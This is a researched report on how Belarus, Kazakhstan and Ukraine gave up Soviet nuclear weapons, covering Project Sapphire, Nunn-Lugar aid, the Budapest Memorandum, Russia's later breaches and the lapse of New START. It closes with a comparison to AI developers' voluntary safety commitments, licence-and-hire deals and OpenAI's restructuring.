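Kazakhstan was the last Soviet republic to declare independence, on 16 December 1991, and had not declared beforehand that it would be non-nuclear. Nazarbayev had wanted to preserve the Soviet Union, and he objected to Russia taking over what the republics had shared. In November 1991 he said that Kazakhstan did not claim to be a nuclear power but would not become a "nuclear hostage" of Russia. He proposed dual control over the weapons.

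Kazakhstan had its own reasons to dislike nuclear weapons. Between 1949 and 1989 the Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, 116 of them above ground. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a protest movement in 1989, and on 29 August 1991, the anniversary of the first test, Nazarbayev ordered the site closed. Suleimenov's movement was close to Nazarbayev, whereas the Chernobyl campaigners in Ukraine and Belarus tended to oppose the authorities.

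Nazarbayev first used the tests to argue that Kazakhstan was a nuclear state. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. When the French foreign minister asked Nazarbayev in January 1992 how Kazakhstan would join the treaty, he replied that it would join as a nuclear state, because the first test there took place in 1949. In April his foreign ministry added that Kazakhstan was a successor of the Soviet Union and that nuclear weapons had been on its soil long before 1967. The ministry concluded that Kazakhstan was a rightful nuclear state, though a "temporary" one that intended to disarm. But the Soviet Union had made and exploded the weapons, so the argument worked only if Kazakhstan inherited Soviet status as well as Soviet territory.

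Secretary Baker told Nazarbayev by telephone on 16 April that the NPT did not allow for a temporary nuclear state. Nazarbayev then asked Baker to remove the promise to join the NPT from the draft Lisbon Protocol, arguing that a protocol to START should deal only with START. The Americans kept the promise in because START alone would have reduced the weapons in Kazakhstan without eliminating them.

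Nazarbayev changed his position in mid-May. On 15 May, Kazakhstan signed a collective security treaty in Tashkent with Russia and several other former Soviet republics. The next day he wrote to President Bush that the treaty had transformed his country's security and that Kazakhstan would join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. He still hoped for an American promise of immediate help if anyone attacked or threatened Kazakhstan. He also proposed that the missiles stay in Kazakhstan under Russian control, and took an officer of the Russian General Staff to Washington to help argue for this.

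The NPT would have allowed this, and the United States itself kept nuclear weapons on allies' territory. But the Bush administration thought the region too unstable and wanted all the weapons in Russia while it could still get them there. Press reports that Kazakhstan had sold nuclear components to Iran, which the Kazakh government denied, strengthened the American position. Nazarbayev gave way and signed the letter promising to remove every weapon. He received only the standard assurances the United States gave non-nuclear members of the NPT. On the same trip he was pursuing an agreement with the American oil company Chevron, which was considering investing $50 billion over forty years in the Tengiz oil field.

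Nationalists in Almaty protested against the decision. Nazarbayev answered that the alliance with Russia would protect the country. His government also released secret documents on the results of the Semipalatinsk tests, now using the tests as an argument for giving the weapons up.

Kazakhstan's parliament approved START in July 1992 but waited until 13 December 1993 to approve the NPT, partly because the government wanted any concessions Ukraine obtained to apply to Kazakhstan too. Only one deputy voted against the NPT. Russia and Kazakhstan agreed in March 1994 that the warheads would leave by mid-1995. All 40 bombers and their roughly 370 cruise missiles were in Russia by mid-1994, and the last warheads followed on 24 April 1995.

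Belarus and Kazakhstan also asked for payment for the uranium in their warheads. Belarus wanted $50 million, about $620,000 for each strategic warhead, and Kazakhstan wanted $1 billion, about $710,000 for each. De Andreis and Calogero report that Belarus had no agreement with Russia by mid-1994 and Kazakhstan had none by the end of that year. By then Ukraine was receiving reactor fuel under the Trilateral Statement.

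### Project Sapphire and the uranium missing from the inventory

The agreements on the Soviet arsenal covered warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers, but not the highly enriched uranium left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project, which was stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. The plant was in a closed city, and even the local authorities had not known about the material. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire*, Kazakh officials discovered it in 1992 while taking stock of what the Soviet government had left behind.

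The uranium was more than 90 per cent enriched, making it suitable for weapons. Frontline's *Project Sapphire* estimates that there was enough for twenty-five bombs of the type dropped on Hiroshima. A thief would not have needed launch codes to use it, so the central command that protected the missiles did not protect the uranium.

Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy in Almaty, was the first US official to learn of the store. He visited in March 1994 with Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, who took samples. Kazakhstan had joined the NPT the month before and now had to account for all its nuclear material to international inspectors. Its government wanted to get rid of the uranium, and the United States agreed to buy it.

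The National Security Archive (2014) has published declassified records of the operation, code-named Project Sapphire. From 14 October to 11 November 1994, a team of 31 Americans worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, to repack the uranium into 448 shipping containers. On 20 and 21 November, two military transport aircraft flew it to Delaware, and trucks then took it to Oak Ridge to be diluted into reactor fuel. The Archive gives the weight as 1,320 pounds, or about 600 kilograms, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms. According to Kazakh accounts, Russia knew about the whole operation.

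Other Soviet nuclear material was hard to account for. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister disclosed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, much more than American analysts had thought. There were early rumours that three tactical warheads had gone to Iran. In 1992 Suleimenov claimed that the missing warheads were at the bottom of a concrete-filled shaft at Semipalatinsk, where technicians had prepared them for a test before the site closed. De Andreis and Calogero found other sources confirming that at least one unexploded device was there. They called for a verified worldwide inventory of warheads and weapons material.

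Kazakhstan later became a custodian of nuclear material for others. In August 2017 the International Atomic Energy Agency opened a facility at the Ulba site to store a reserve of low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel. The agency owns and manages the reserve, and Kazakhstan is responsible for its security. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan has more recently offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States.

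### Nunn-Lugar aid and the science centres

Project Sapphire was one of the first successes of a larger American programme. In November 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million on transporting, storing, guarding and destroying Soviet weapons. Congress later renewed the programme and expanded it to include housing for former officers and the conversion of arms factories. By September 1994 Congress had authorised $1.6 billion in all, of which $330 million had expired unspent.

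The table gives the main sums for each country. They come from different dates and cover different parts of the programme, so they cannot be added up.

| Country | American aid | What it paid for | Japanese aid pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $130 million for dismantling strategic weapons, and $90 million for a plutonium store | Cranes, plasma cutters and bulldozers; design and equipment for the store | $80 million |
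| Ukraine | $185 million for dismantling strategic weapons | Destruction of missiles and silos, including a plant to cut up SS-19s and burn their toxic fuel | $17 million |
| Kazakhstan | $170 million pledged by February 1994 | Destruction of missiles and silos ($70 million planned), controls on nuclear material and exports, conversion of arms factories | $11 million |
| Belarus | $120 million available by the end of 1996, of which $77 million was committed | Conversion of arms factories, nuclear safety, export controls, environmental clean-up | $8 million |

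The Defense Department had released only $31 million of the aid by mid-1993, a year and a half after the law passed, and $434 million by September 1994. Each recipient first had to sign an agreement exempting American contractors from taxes and customs duties, which Ukraine did only in October 1993 and Kazakhstan in December. Russia and Kazakhstan had both agreed to disarmament, but work on Kazakhstan's silos also stalled because they had not settled which of them controlled the silos and was responsible for destroying them.

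Donors also wanted to know where their money went. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (1994) allowed Japan to check how Kazakhstan used the aid, including by visiting the sites. A joint committee could suspend funding if Kazakhstan broke the terms.

Governments could remove warheads and uranium, but the people who knew how to make them stayed behind, and many were short of money. In July 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported that staff at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay. To discourage weapons scientists from selling their skills, foreign governments had agreed in 1992 to set up a science centre in Moscow for the whole Commonwealth and another in Kiev for Ukraine. The centres would pay the scientists for peaceful research, such as work on reactor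 safety or medical imaging.

The European Union gave the Moscow centre $29 million, the United States $25 million, Japan $17 million and Canada $2.5 million. In 1994 the centre's board approved 54 projects, which would employ more than 3,000 scientists and engineers for three years at a cost of about $26 million. That is less than $3,000 per person per year, before subtracting the cost of any equipment. The Kiev centre, with $10 million from the United States, $2 million from Canada and some money from Sweden, had not begun work when De Andreis and Calogero wrote. They describe progress on both centres as "painfully slow".

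### The three cases side by side

| | Belarus | Kazakhstan | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads in 1991 | 81 | About 1,410 | About 1,700 to 1,900 |
| Tactical warheads in 1991 | Estimates from just over 100 to 725 | Uncertain | About 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Operational control | None | None | None, though Ukrainian troops guarded stored warheads by mid-1993 |
| Claim made | Equal standing under START, but no claim to keep weapons | "Temporary" nuclear-weapon state | Legal ownership of the weapons |
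| Price received | American aid and security assurances | American aid and security assurances | American aid, security assurances, reactor fuel and cancelled debt |
| Joined the NPT | 22 July 1993 | 14 February 1994 | 5 December 1994 |
| Last warhead removed | November 1996 | 24 April 1995 | 31 May 1996 |

*Assurances Are Not Guarantees* points out that all three countries received the same security assurances. Ukraine won fuel and debt relief by bargaining longer, but it did not win a stronger promise of protection.

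### Why all three disarmed

Scholars have offered at least six explanations for why the three states gave up their weapons. Two, the lack of usable control and the NPT's legal categories, fit all three states. Fear of Russia fits only Ukraine, and it explains Ukraine's delay better than its decision to disarm. The other explanations fit each state to a different degree.

**None of the three governments could launch the missiles on its soil.** Kazakhstan had uranium mines and a fuel plant but could not enrich uranium or build missiles, and it could not count on the loyalty of its mostly Slavic missile officers. Ukraine had more of the necessary industry, but in April 1992 the director of Khartron, the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems, said that Ukraine could not even install a device to block launches without Russia's agreement.

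This explains why no state kept an independent arsenal, but not why the weapons had to leave. Nazarbayev and the Belarusian old guard were content to let Russia keep controlling the missiles in their countries. The missiles left because the United States wanted them in Russia and the Russian government agreed.

**The cost of upkeep** fits Belarus best as an explanation, since a small country had inherited a very large Soviet military establishment and looked to Russia to relieve it of the expense. In Ukraine, cost could also be a reason to keep the weapons. Volodymyr Tolubko, the former missile commander, maintained that a nuclear deterrent would cost less than modernising a large conventional army. Cost was also no reason to reject Nazarbayev's proposal, under which Russia would have kept control of the missiles.

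Western recognition depended on a promise to disarm, which gave Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine a reason to cooperate in December 1991. That reason was weaker afterwards. The United States recognised Kazakhstan on 25 December without an official pledge, and Ukraine bargained for almost three years after it was recognised.

Money mattered most to Kazakhstan, which wanted American investment in its oil. Potter adds that Kazakhstan hoped to build a civilian nuclear industry and would have lost access to normal nuclear trade if it had defied the NPT. In Ukraine, economic crisis made Western loans urgent by 1994. Money is a weaker explanation for Belarus. Its parliament voted to join the NPT five months before the United States announced a first $59 million in aid, although officials had signed an aid agreement the previous October and probably expected some help.

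Budjeryn gives **the NPT's legal categories** more weight than earlier accounts did. Under ordinary rules of succession, the three states had a respectable claim to Soviet military property, and nobody disputed their right to Soviet tanks. The NPT blocked the same claim for nuclear weapons because it had no category for a temporary nuclear state or for a state that owned nuclear weapons without controlling them. Kazakhstan and Ukraine both tried to fit their claims to the treaty instead of rejecting it. Budjeryn's newer article, *Structure amid change* (2026), extends the argument to the arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow, which also limited the options that governments considered legitimate.

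The NPT's influence is hard to separate from that of the United States and Russia, which were both the treaty's guardians and the two powers pressing for disarmament. Budjeryn argues that their pressure might have backfired without a widely accepted treaty behind it, especially in Ukraine. She thinks Ukraine would probably still have disarmed without the treaty, but more slowly and after a greater American effort. Belarus, which had tried to join the NPT before independence, would probably have given up its weapons anyway.

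**Fear of Russia** first led Ukrainian leaders to renounce the weapons and then, from early 1992, to demand guarantees before giving them up. Trust in Russia made it easier for Belarus to send the missiles there. Kazakhstan allied itself with Russia, and Potter notes that some influential Kazakhs saw China as the country they would need to deter.

Anti-nuclear feeling had the most lasting effect in Belarus, where the opposition was too weak to turn the weapons into a national cause. In Ukraine, opposition parties held about a quarter of the seats in parliament, and by 1992 the dispute with Russia had replaced Chernobyl as their main concern. In Kazakhstan, Nazarbayev largely decided how the memory of nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk was used.

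Western policy also made the weapons seem more valuable. Visiting delegations asked about warheads before they asked about collapsing economies, and some leaders concluded that holding on to the weapons for a while would keep Washington interested. A few argued that if Yugoslavia had been a nuclear state, the West would never have let it descend into war.

All three states disarmed, so comparing them cannot show which of the shared causes was essential. The cases were also not independent, since the states faced the same two powers at the same time and Kazakhstan delayed its NPT vote to see what Ukraine would get. The comparison is more useful for explaining why their outcomes differed. Ukraine had the most weapons, the strongest industry and the greatest fear of Russia, and it held out longest and received the most in return.

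## What became of the promises after 1996

By the end of 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent away every nuclear warhead on their soil. The parties still had to finish START's cuts by its deadline and honour the assurances to Ukraine, which had no end date.

| Promise | Who owed it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have no nuclear weapons of their own | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Kept |
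| Meet START's limits by December 2001 | The United States and the four Soviet successors | Kept |
| Respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force | Russia, the United States, Britain | Russia broke it in 2014 and again in 2022 |
| Refrain from economic coercion of Ukraine | Russia, the United States, Britain | Russia broke it with a trade embargo |
| Consult if a question arises about the assurances | All four signatories at Budapest | Russia stayed away in 2014 |
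| Not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine | Russia, the United States, Britain | Kept |

### The three states stayed non-nuclear

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan have not built or acquired a nuclear weapon since 1996. Atomic Archive records that they had no strategic nuclear forces left at the end of 2001. Kazakhstan went further in 2006 by signing a treaty with its four Central Asian neighbours that bans nuclear weapons from the region.

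Ukraine's parliament attached a condition to joining the NPT, according to WISE's *NPT and East Europe*, a report from the time by an anti-nuclear group. Ukraine could re-examine its position on the treaty if a nuclear state put economic or military pressure on it. Russia's actions in 2014 met that condition. The NPT also allows any member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. Ukraine has never given notice. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, then explained that he was asking for membership.

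### Ukraine's request for consultations

In late February 2014, after mass protests drove Ukraine's president from Kiev, Russian troops without insignia took over Crimea. Russia annexed it on 18 March and then supported an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine.

The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), known as the Budapest Memorandum, gave Ukraine little to use in response. Paragraph 4, on going to the UN Security Council, covers only nuclear attacks and threats, so Ukraine could rely only on the duty to consult in paragraph 6. The memorandum sets no deadline for consultations, no penalty for refusing to attend and no procedure for deciding who is right. It also does not release Ukraine from its own promise if another signatory breaks one.

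Ukraine asked for consultations in early March. According to the UK government's *UK's response to the situation in Ukraine*, European Union foreign ministers called on Russia to agree without delay and threatened to suspend visa talks and consider targeted measures. The British and US foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March. The UK government's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine on Budapest* (2014) says that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, "was invited but didn't attend". The three ministers accused Russia of a "continued violation of Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity". Russia later denied any breach, according to SIPRI.

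Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* counts Lavrov's absence from the consultations as a separate breach, in addition to Russia's use of force and trade embargo. Britain and the United States met their duty to consult just by attending. The Memorandum did not require the sanctions they imposed or the weapons they later sent.

The Security Council could not help either, because Russia vetoed a resolution on Crimea on 15 March. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

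Ukraine registered the Memorandum with the United Nations as a treaty on 2 October 2014, almost twenty years after signing it. Belarus had registered its own version, the *Memorandum of Security Assurances in connection with the Republic of Belarus Accession* (1994), in September 2012. Registration lets a state rely on a treaty before UN bodies, but it does not turn a political document into a treaty. In April 2013, after complaints that US sanctions on Belarus broke the memorandum's promise not to use economic coercion, the American embassy in Minsk replied that the document was not legally binding. A year later, that reply made it harder for Washington to accuse Russia of breaking a treaty rather than a political promise.

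At the Munich Security Conference on 19 February 2022, Zelensky said that Ukraine had sought consultations three times since 2014 without success and would now try a fourth time. If that failed too, he said, Ukraine would be entitled to doubt the whole bargain of 1994. Russia invaded five days later. It vetoed a Security Council resolution on 25 February, and on 2 March the General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw.

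By then President Vladimir Putin had put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert. This was arguably a nuclear threat of the kind paragraph 4 covers, but Russia would have vetoed any Security Council action against itself.

### Russia's defence

Putin's first defence, on 4 March 2014, was about state succession. He argued that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, a new state might have emerged there, and Russia had signed no binding agreements with that state. But a state keeps its treaties through a revolution. Russia also departed from the argument within weeks, when it formally terminated its agreements with Ukraine on the Black Sea Fleet's base, which would have been unnecessary if the other party had ceased to exist.

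In remarks carried in Kyiv Post's *UNIAN: Lavrov forgets text of Budapest Memorandum*, Lavrov relied on the text of the Memorandum, which he said contains "one single legal obligation", not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. He added that Russia had never undertaken to recognise a "coup", and that the people behind it had themselves violated Ukraine's integrity.

The wording does not support him. The English text uses the word "obligation" only in the paragraph on force, so if only one paragraph were binding, it would be that one. The Russian version, which is equally valid, uses the same word, *obyazatelstvo*, in all five paragraphs. The signatories also made their promises to Ukraine, regardless of who governed it.

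In 2022 Putin claimed self-defence under the UN Charter, on behalf of two breakaway regions that Russia had recognised as states three days earlier. The Memorandum contains an exception for self-defence but names nobody to judge whether a signatory has invoked it honestly, so Russia could claim it without proving anything to the other signatories.

### Russian weapons in Belarus

Belarus's 1994 constitution included the aim of making the country neutral and its territory a nuclear-free zone. The government held a referendum that removed both aims on 27 February 2022, three days after Russian forces invaded Ukraine using Belarus as a base. Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and said in June that the first warheads had arrived.

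The Russian government says it has kept control of the warheads. If so, the arrangement resembles the one Nazarbayev proposed for Kazakhstan in 1992. Belarus would then not have broken the NPT, by the reasoning American lawyers used that year. It also has not clearly broken the commitment in Shushkevich's letter to President Bush, which covered the strategic weapons then in Belarus and did not rule out hosting others later.

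Russia has since added a longer-range missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) uses satellite images to identify a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border as the likely site. The analysts say the missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads and probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prohibited. In September 2019, a month after the United States left that treaty, Lukashenko said that Belarus intended to keep observing it (Ivanova, 2026, *History of Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements*).

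On 18 November 2026 the Belarusian foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, called the deployment a "forced measure" prompted by military build-ups in the European Union, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026). A week later the opposition site Charter 97 (2026) reported that Lukashenko had told the French magazine *Le Point* he did not rule out withdrawing the missiles if it helped bring peace. He had also treated the missiles then in Belarus as something to trade in the 1990s, but Russia decided the matter. It probably would again, since the current weapons are Russian.

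### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021 the two governments extended it to 5 February 2026.

The war in Ukraine undermined New START before it expired. Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February 2023, which ended the exchange of data. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks. Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits. In January 2025, the State Department judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but was highly confident that it had not exceeded the limit on a large scale.

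In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump at first called this a good idea. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty then expired without a formal American reply. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes this as an explicit rejection.

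The two governments wanted different things from a successor treaty. Washington wanted it to cover Russia's tactical weapons, which New START had left out, and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

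Either side could therefore release the other from restraint by deploying more warheads, and without inspections neither could easily prove that it had not done so. In July a Russian envoy, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged that the United States had not officially announced an increase. But he complained that it had confirmed it was ready to bring warheads out of reserve and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026).

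The most recent diplomacy has produced no limits. On 11 November the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization, whose members include Belarus and Kazakhstan, expressed regret that Russia's proposal had failed (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters there were no grounds for formal talks with the United States, with or without China (Kommersant, 2026).

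Letting these limits lapse did not break the Soviet settlement, since START itself had run for only fifteen years. But the bargain now looks more lopsided than it did in 1994, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up their weapons permanently, while the limits on Russia's arsenal were always temporary.

### Whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons

The best-known argument for Ukraine keeping nuclear weapons is "The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent", which the American political scientist John Mearsheimer published in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1993. Mearsheimer expected Russia and Ukraine to become rivals over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and the large Russian minority in Ukraine. He argued that Ukraine could not hold off a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces and that no Western state would promise to fight for it. He concluded that nuclear weapons were Ukraine's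 only reliable protection and that the United States should help it acquire a secure arsenal instead of pressing it to disarm.

He was right about the danger and the missing guarantee. He also predicted that Ukraine would probably keep the weapons whatever Washington did, but Ukraine gave them up within three years.

Steven Miller, a Harvard specialist in international security, replied in the same issue. He argued that a nuclear arsenal could make Ukraine less safe by provoking Russia before the force was ready and by turning the West against Ukraine. The technical evidence supports Miller on the first danger. Ukraine could not use the missiles it had inherited, so Mearsheimer's deterrent would have required a new weapons programme. Ukraine would have had to finish it during an economic collapse, while Russia watched and Western loans dwindled.

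The programme may still have been possible. Ukraine had much of the necessary industry, and poorer countries have since built nuclear weapons. Nobody can say whether Russia would have attacked before the programme was finished, or whether an arsenal would have deterred it in 2014, when it took Crimea almost without fighting. A nuclear threat over Crimea would have been hard to believe when Ukraine was not defending it with ordinary troops.

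Bill Clinton, who had pressed Kravchuk in January 1994 not to back out, expressed regret in an April 2023 interview with the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. He said he felt a personal stake because he had persuaded Ukraine to give up the weapons, and that Ukrainians believed Russia would not have invaded if they had kept them. His regret is good evidence that the American side misjudged Russia, but it does not show whether Ukraine could have had a working deterrent. Budjeryn told NPR in February 2022 that keeping the weapons would have badly hurt Ukraine economically and diplomatically. She thought the popular story that Ukraine exchanged the arsenal for a piece of paper was too simple.

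### Custody and assurances as separate decisions

Much of this debate conflates the decision to concentrate the weapons in Russia with the decision to offer Ukraine only weak assurances in return. The governments could have concentrated the weapons in Russia and still given Ukraine stronger assurances.

The case for concentrating custody in Russia was strongest for the tactical weapons, which were numerous, portable and sometimes badly locked. It was also good for strategic warheads, since only Russia had the plants and specialists to maintain or safely dismantle them. But this arrangement gave sole custody to the state Ukraine most feared. Russia's arsenal has since helped to deter Western governments from fighting on Ukraine's side, although Russia would have had thousands of warheads even if Ukraine had never sent it any.

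Some of the transferred equipment did more direct harm. In 1999 Ukraine agreed to give Russia eleven heavy bombers and several hundred cruise missiles, without nuclear warheads, to pay off gas debts. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2022 that Russia was firing missiles from that batch at Ukraine. Ukraine was already destroying other bombers with American aid, and destroying these missiles too would have prevented their use.

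A different custodian would not have fixed the faults in the assurances. Ukraine had nothing left to withhold after May 1996, and the Memorandum did not specify what Britain or the United States would do if Russia broke its promises. More signatories would not have helped much. France and China gave Ukraine similar assurances separately, as Euromaidan Press (2014) notes, and neither had to do anything specific when Russia took Crimea. Advance commitments to impose sanctions or supply arms after an attack would have given Ukraine something definite to invoke, even without a promise to send troops. It is doubtful that Ukraine could have obtained them, because American officials had refused to take on new obligations and Ukraine's economy was too weak for it to hold out for long.

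## AI developers' promises and the first sales and restructurings, 2018 to 2025

The Soviet Union's successors worked out who owed each of its treaty duties only after it had dissolved. AI developers have mostly not settled who would inherit their commitments if they ceased to exist. None of the best-known voluntary promises they made between 2018 and 2025 names a successor, and only one mentions the developer ceasing to exist.

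### What the developers promised

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit research laboratory. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, according to the text kept by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

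Under this clause, OpenAI would stop competing with another developer and help it instead, which could mean handing over staff, research and perhaps weights. The other developer would not have to take on OpenAI's promises. The clause also commits only OpenAI, so a company that bought OpenAI's weights could go on competing.

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have both employees and outsiders test new models before release, and to protect unreleased weights by limiting access to staff who needed it. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no provision for a signatory that merges,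 sells its weights or closes.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below the thresholds in its framework. The commitments have no end date and no clause on successors.

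Anthropic made the only one of these promises that is specifically about frozen weights. On 4 November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep a record of the interview. In January 2026 Anthropic restated the commitment on weights in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and said it would try to preserve them even after the company had ceased to exist.

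The firm part of Anthropic's promise ends just when a successor would take over, and the company has named no custodian for the time after that. The promise is also meant to preserve model weights, whereas the Soviet settlement was meant to end with dismantled warheads and diluted uranium. Anthropic's archive grows with every release, and whoever takes over the company will receive all of it.

### Three developers that lost their staff

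Within five months in 2024, three American developers made licence-and-hire deals with larger companies.

| Developer | Who took the people | Who had the weights afterwards | Commitments signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of about 70 staff | Inflection kept its models, and Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence | White House, and Seoul two months after the deal |
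| Adept, June 2024 | Amazon hired the chief executive, other founders and about two-thirds of the staff | Adept kept its models, and Amazon licensed them with some of the data | Neither |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google hired both founders and about 30 of some 130 staff | Character.AI kept its models, and Google took a non-exclusive licence | Neither |

In each case the original developer kept ownership of its models, and a second company acquired the right to use the technology. No Soviet successor state could have made such a deal for its warheads, because a state no longer had a warhead after transferring it, as Ukraine did to Russia.

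Of the three, only Inflection signed either set of commitments. It survived under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI tools to businesses. It signed the Seoul commitments after most of the people who had built its models had moved to Microsoft. In November 2024 White said Inflection was no longer competing to build the next generation of models.

The Chinese company 01.AI, which also signed the Seoul commitments, took a similar course. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that it would stop training the largest models, and some of its staff moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. At the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and neither Inflection nor 01.AI was among them.

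Neither company announced that it was withdrawing its promises, but the promises had little left to apply to, because the Seoul commitments concern frontier models and neither company was building any. The models they had already trained still existed, but if a company had never written a safety framework, none covered its existing models.

The loss was smaller than it might have been, because Microsoft had also signed both sets of commitments. Amazon and Google had too, so the staff of Adept and Character.AI, which had signed neither, moved to companies that had made these commitments. This was luck, because neither set would have stopped Inflection from licensing its models to a company that had promised nothing.

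Regulators and courts had to decide whether these deals had transferred a business. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the licence, counted as a merger, but cleared it. After a teenage user of Character.AI died by suicide, his mother sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided how far Google was responsible for what Character.AI had built.

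### OpenAI's first plan and the objections to it

OpenAI changed its legal form but kept its staff and weights. Two state governments used the change to make some of its promises enforceable.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit controlled this arm, capped investors' profits from it and reserved the right to govern AGI. Willison (2026) traces a related clause in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its largest early investor, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI was achieved.

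In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, the new company would have run the whole business. The nonprofit would have become a charity for health care, education and science, with no more say over AI safety than any other minority shareholder.

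The attorneys general of Delaware and California could oppose OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. She wanted the safety mission to come before profit, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the company, receive a fair share of the money, and have access to the technology.

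In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta that month, however, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and that many of its opponents' arguments did not hold up when the facts were fairly presented. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI also justified restructuring in the letter on the grounds that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role.

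In September the attorneys general again pressed OpenAI, writing to its board about deaths linked to its chatbot, ChatGPT. They warned that they would enforce the company's charitable mission, including the safe deployment of AI. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025 and acknowledged in its announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, that it had made several changes as a result of its discussions with the attorneys general.

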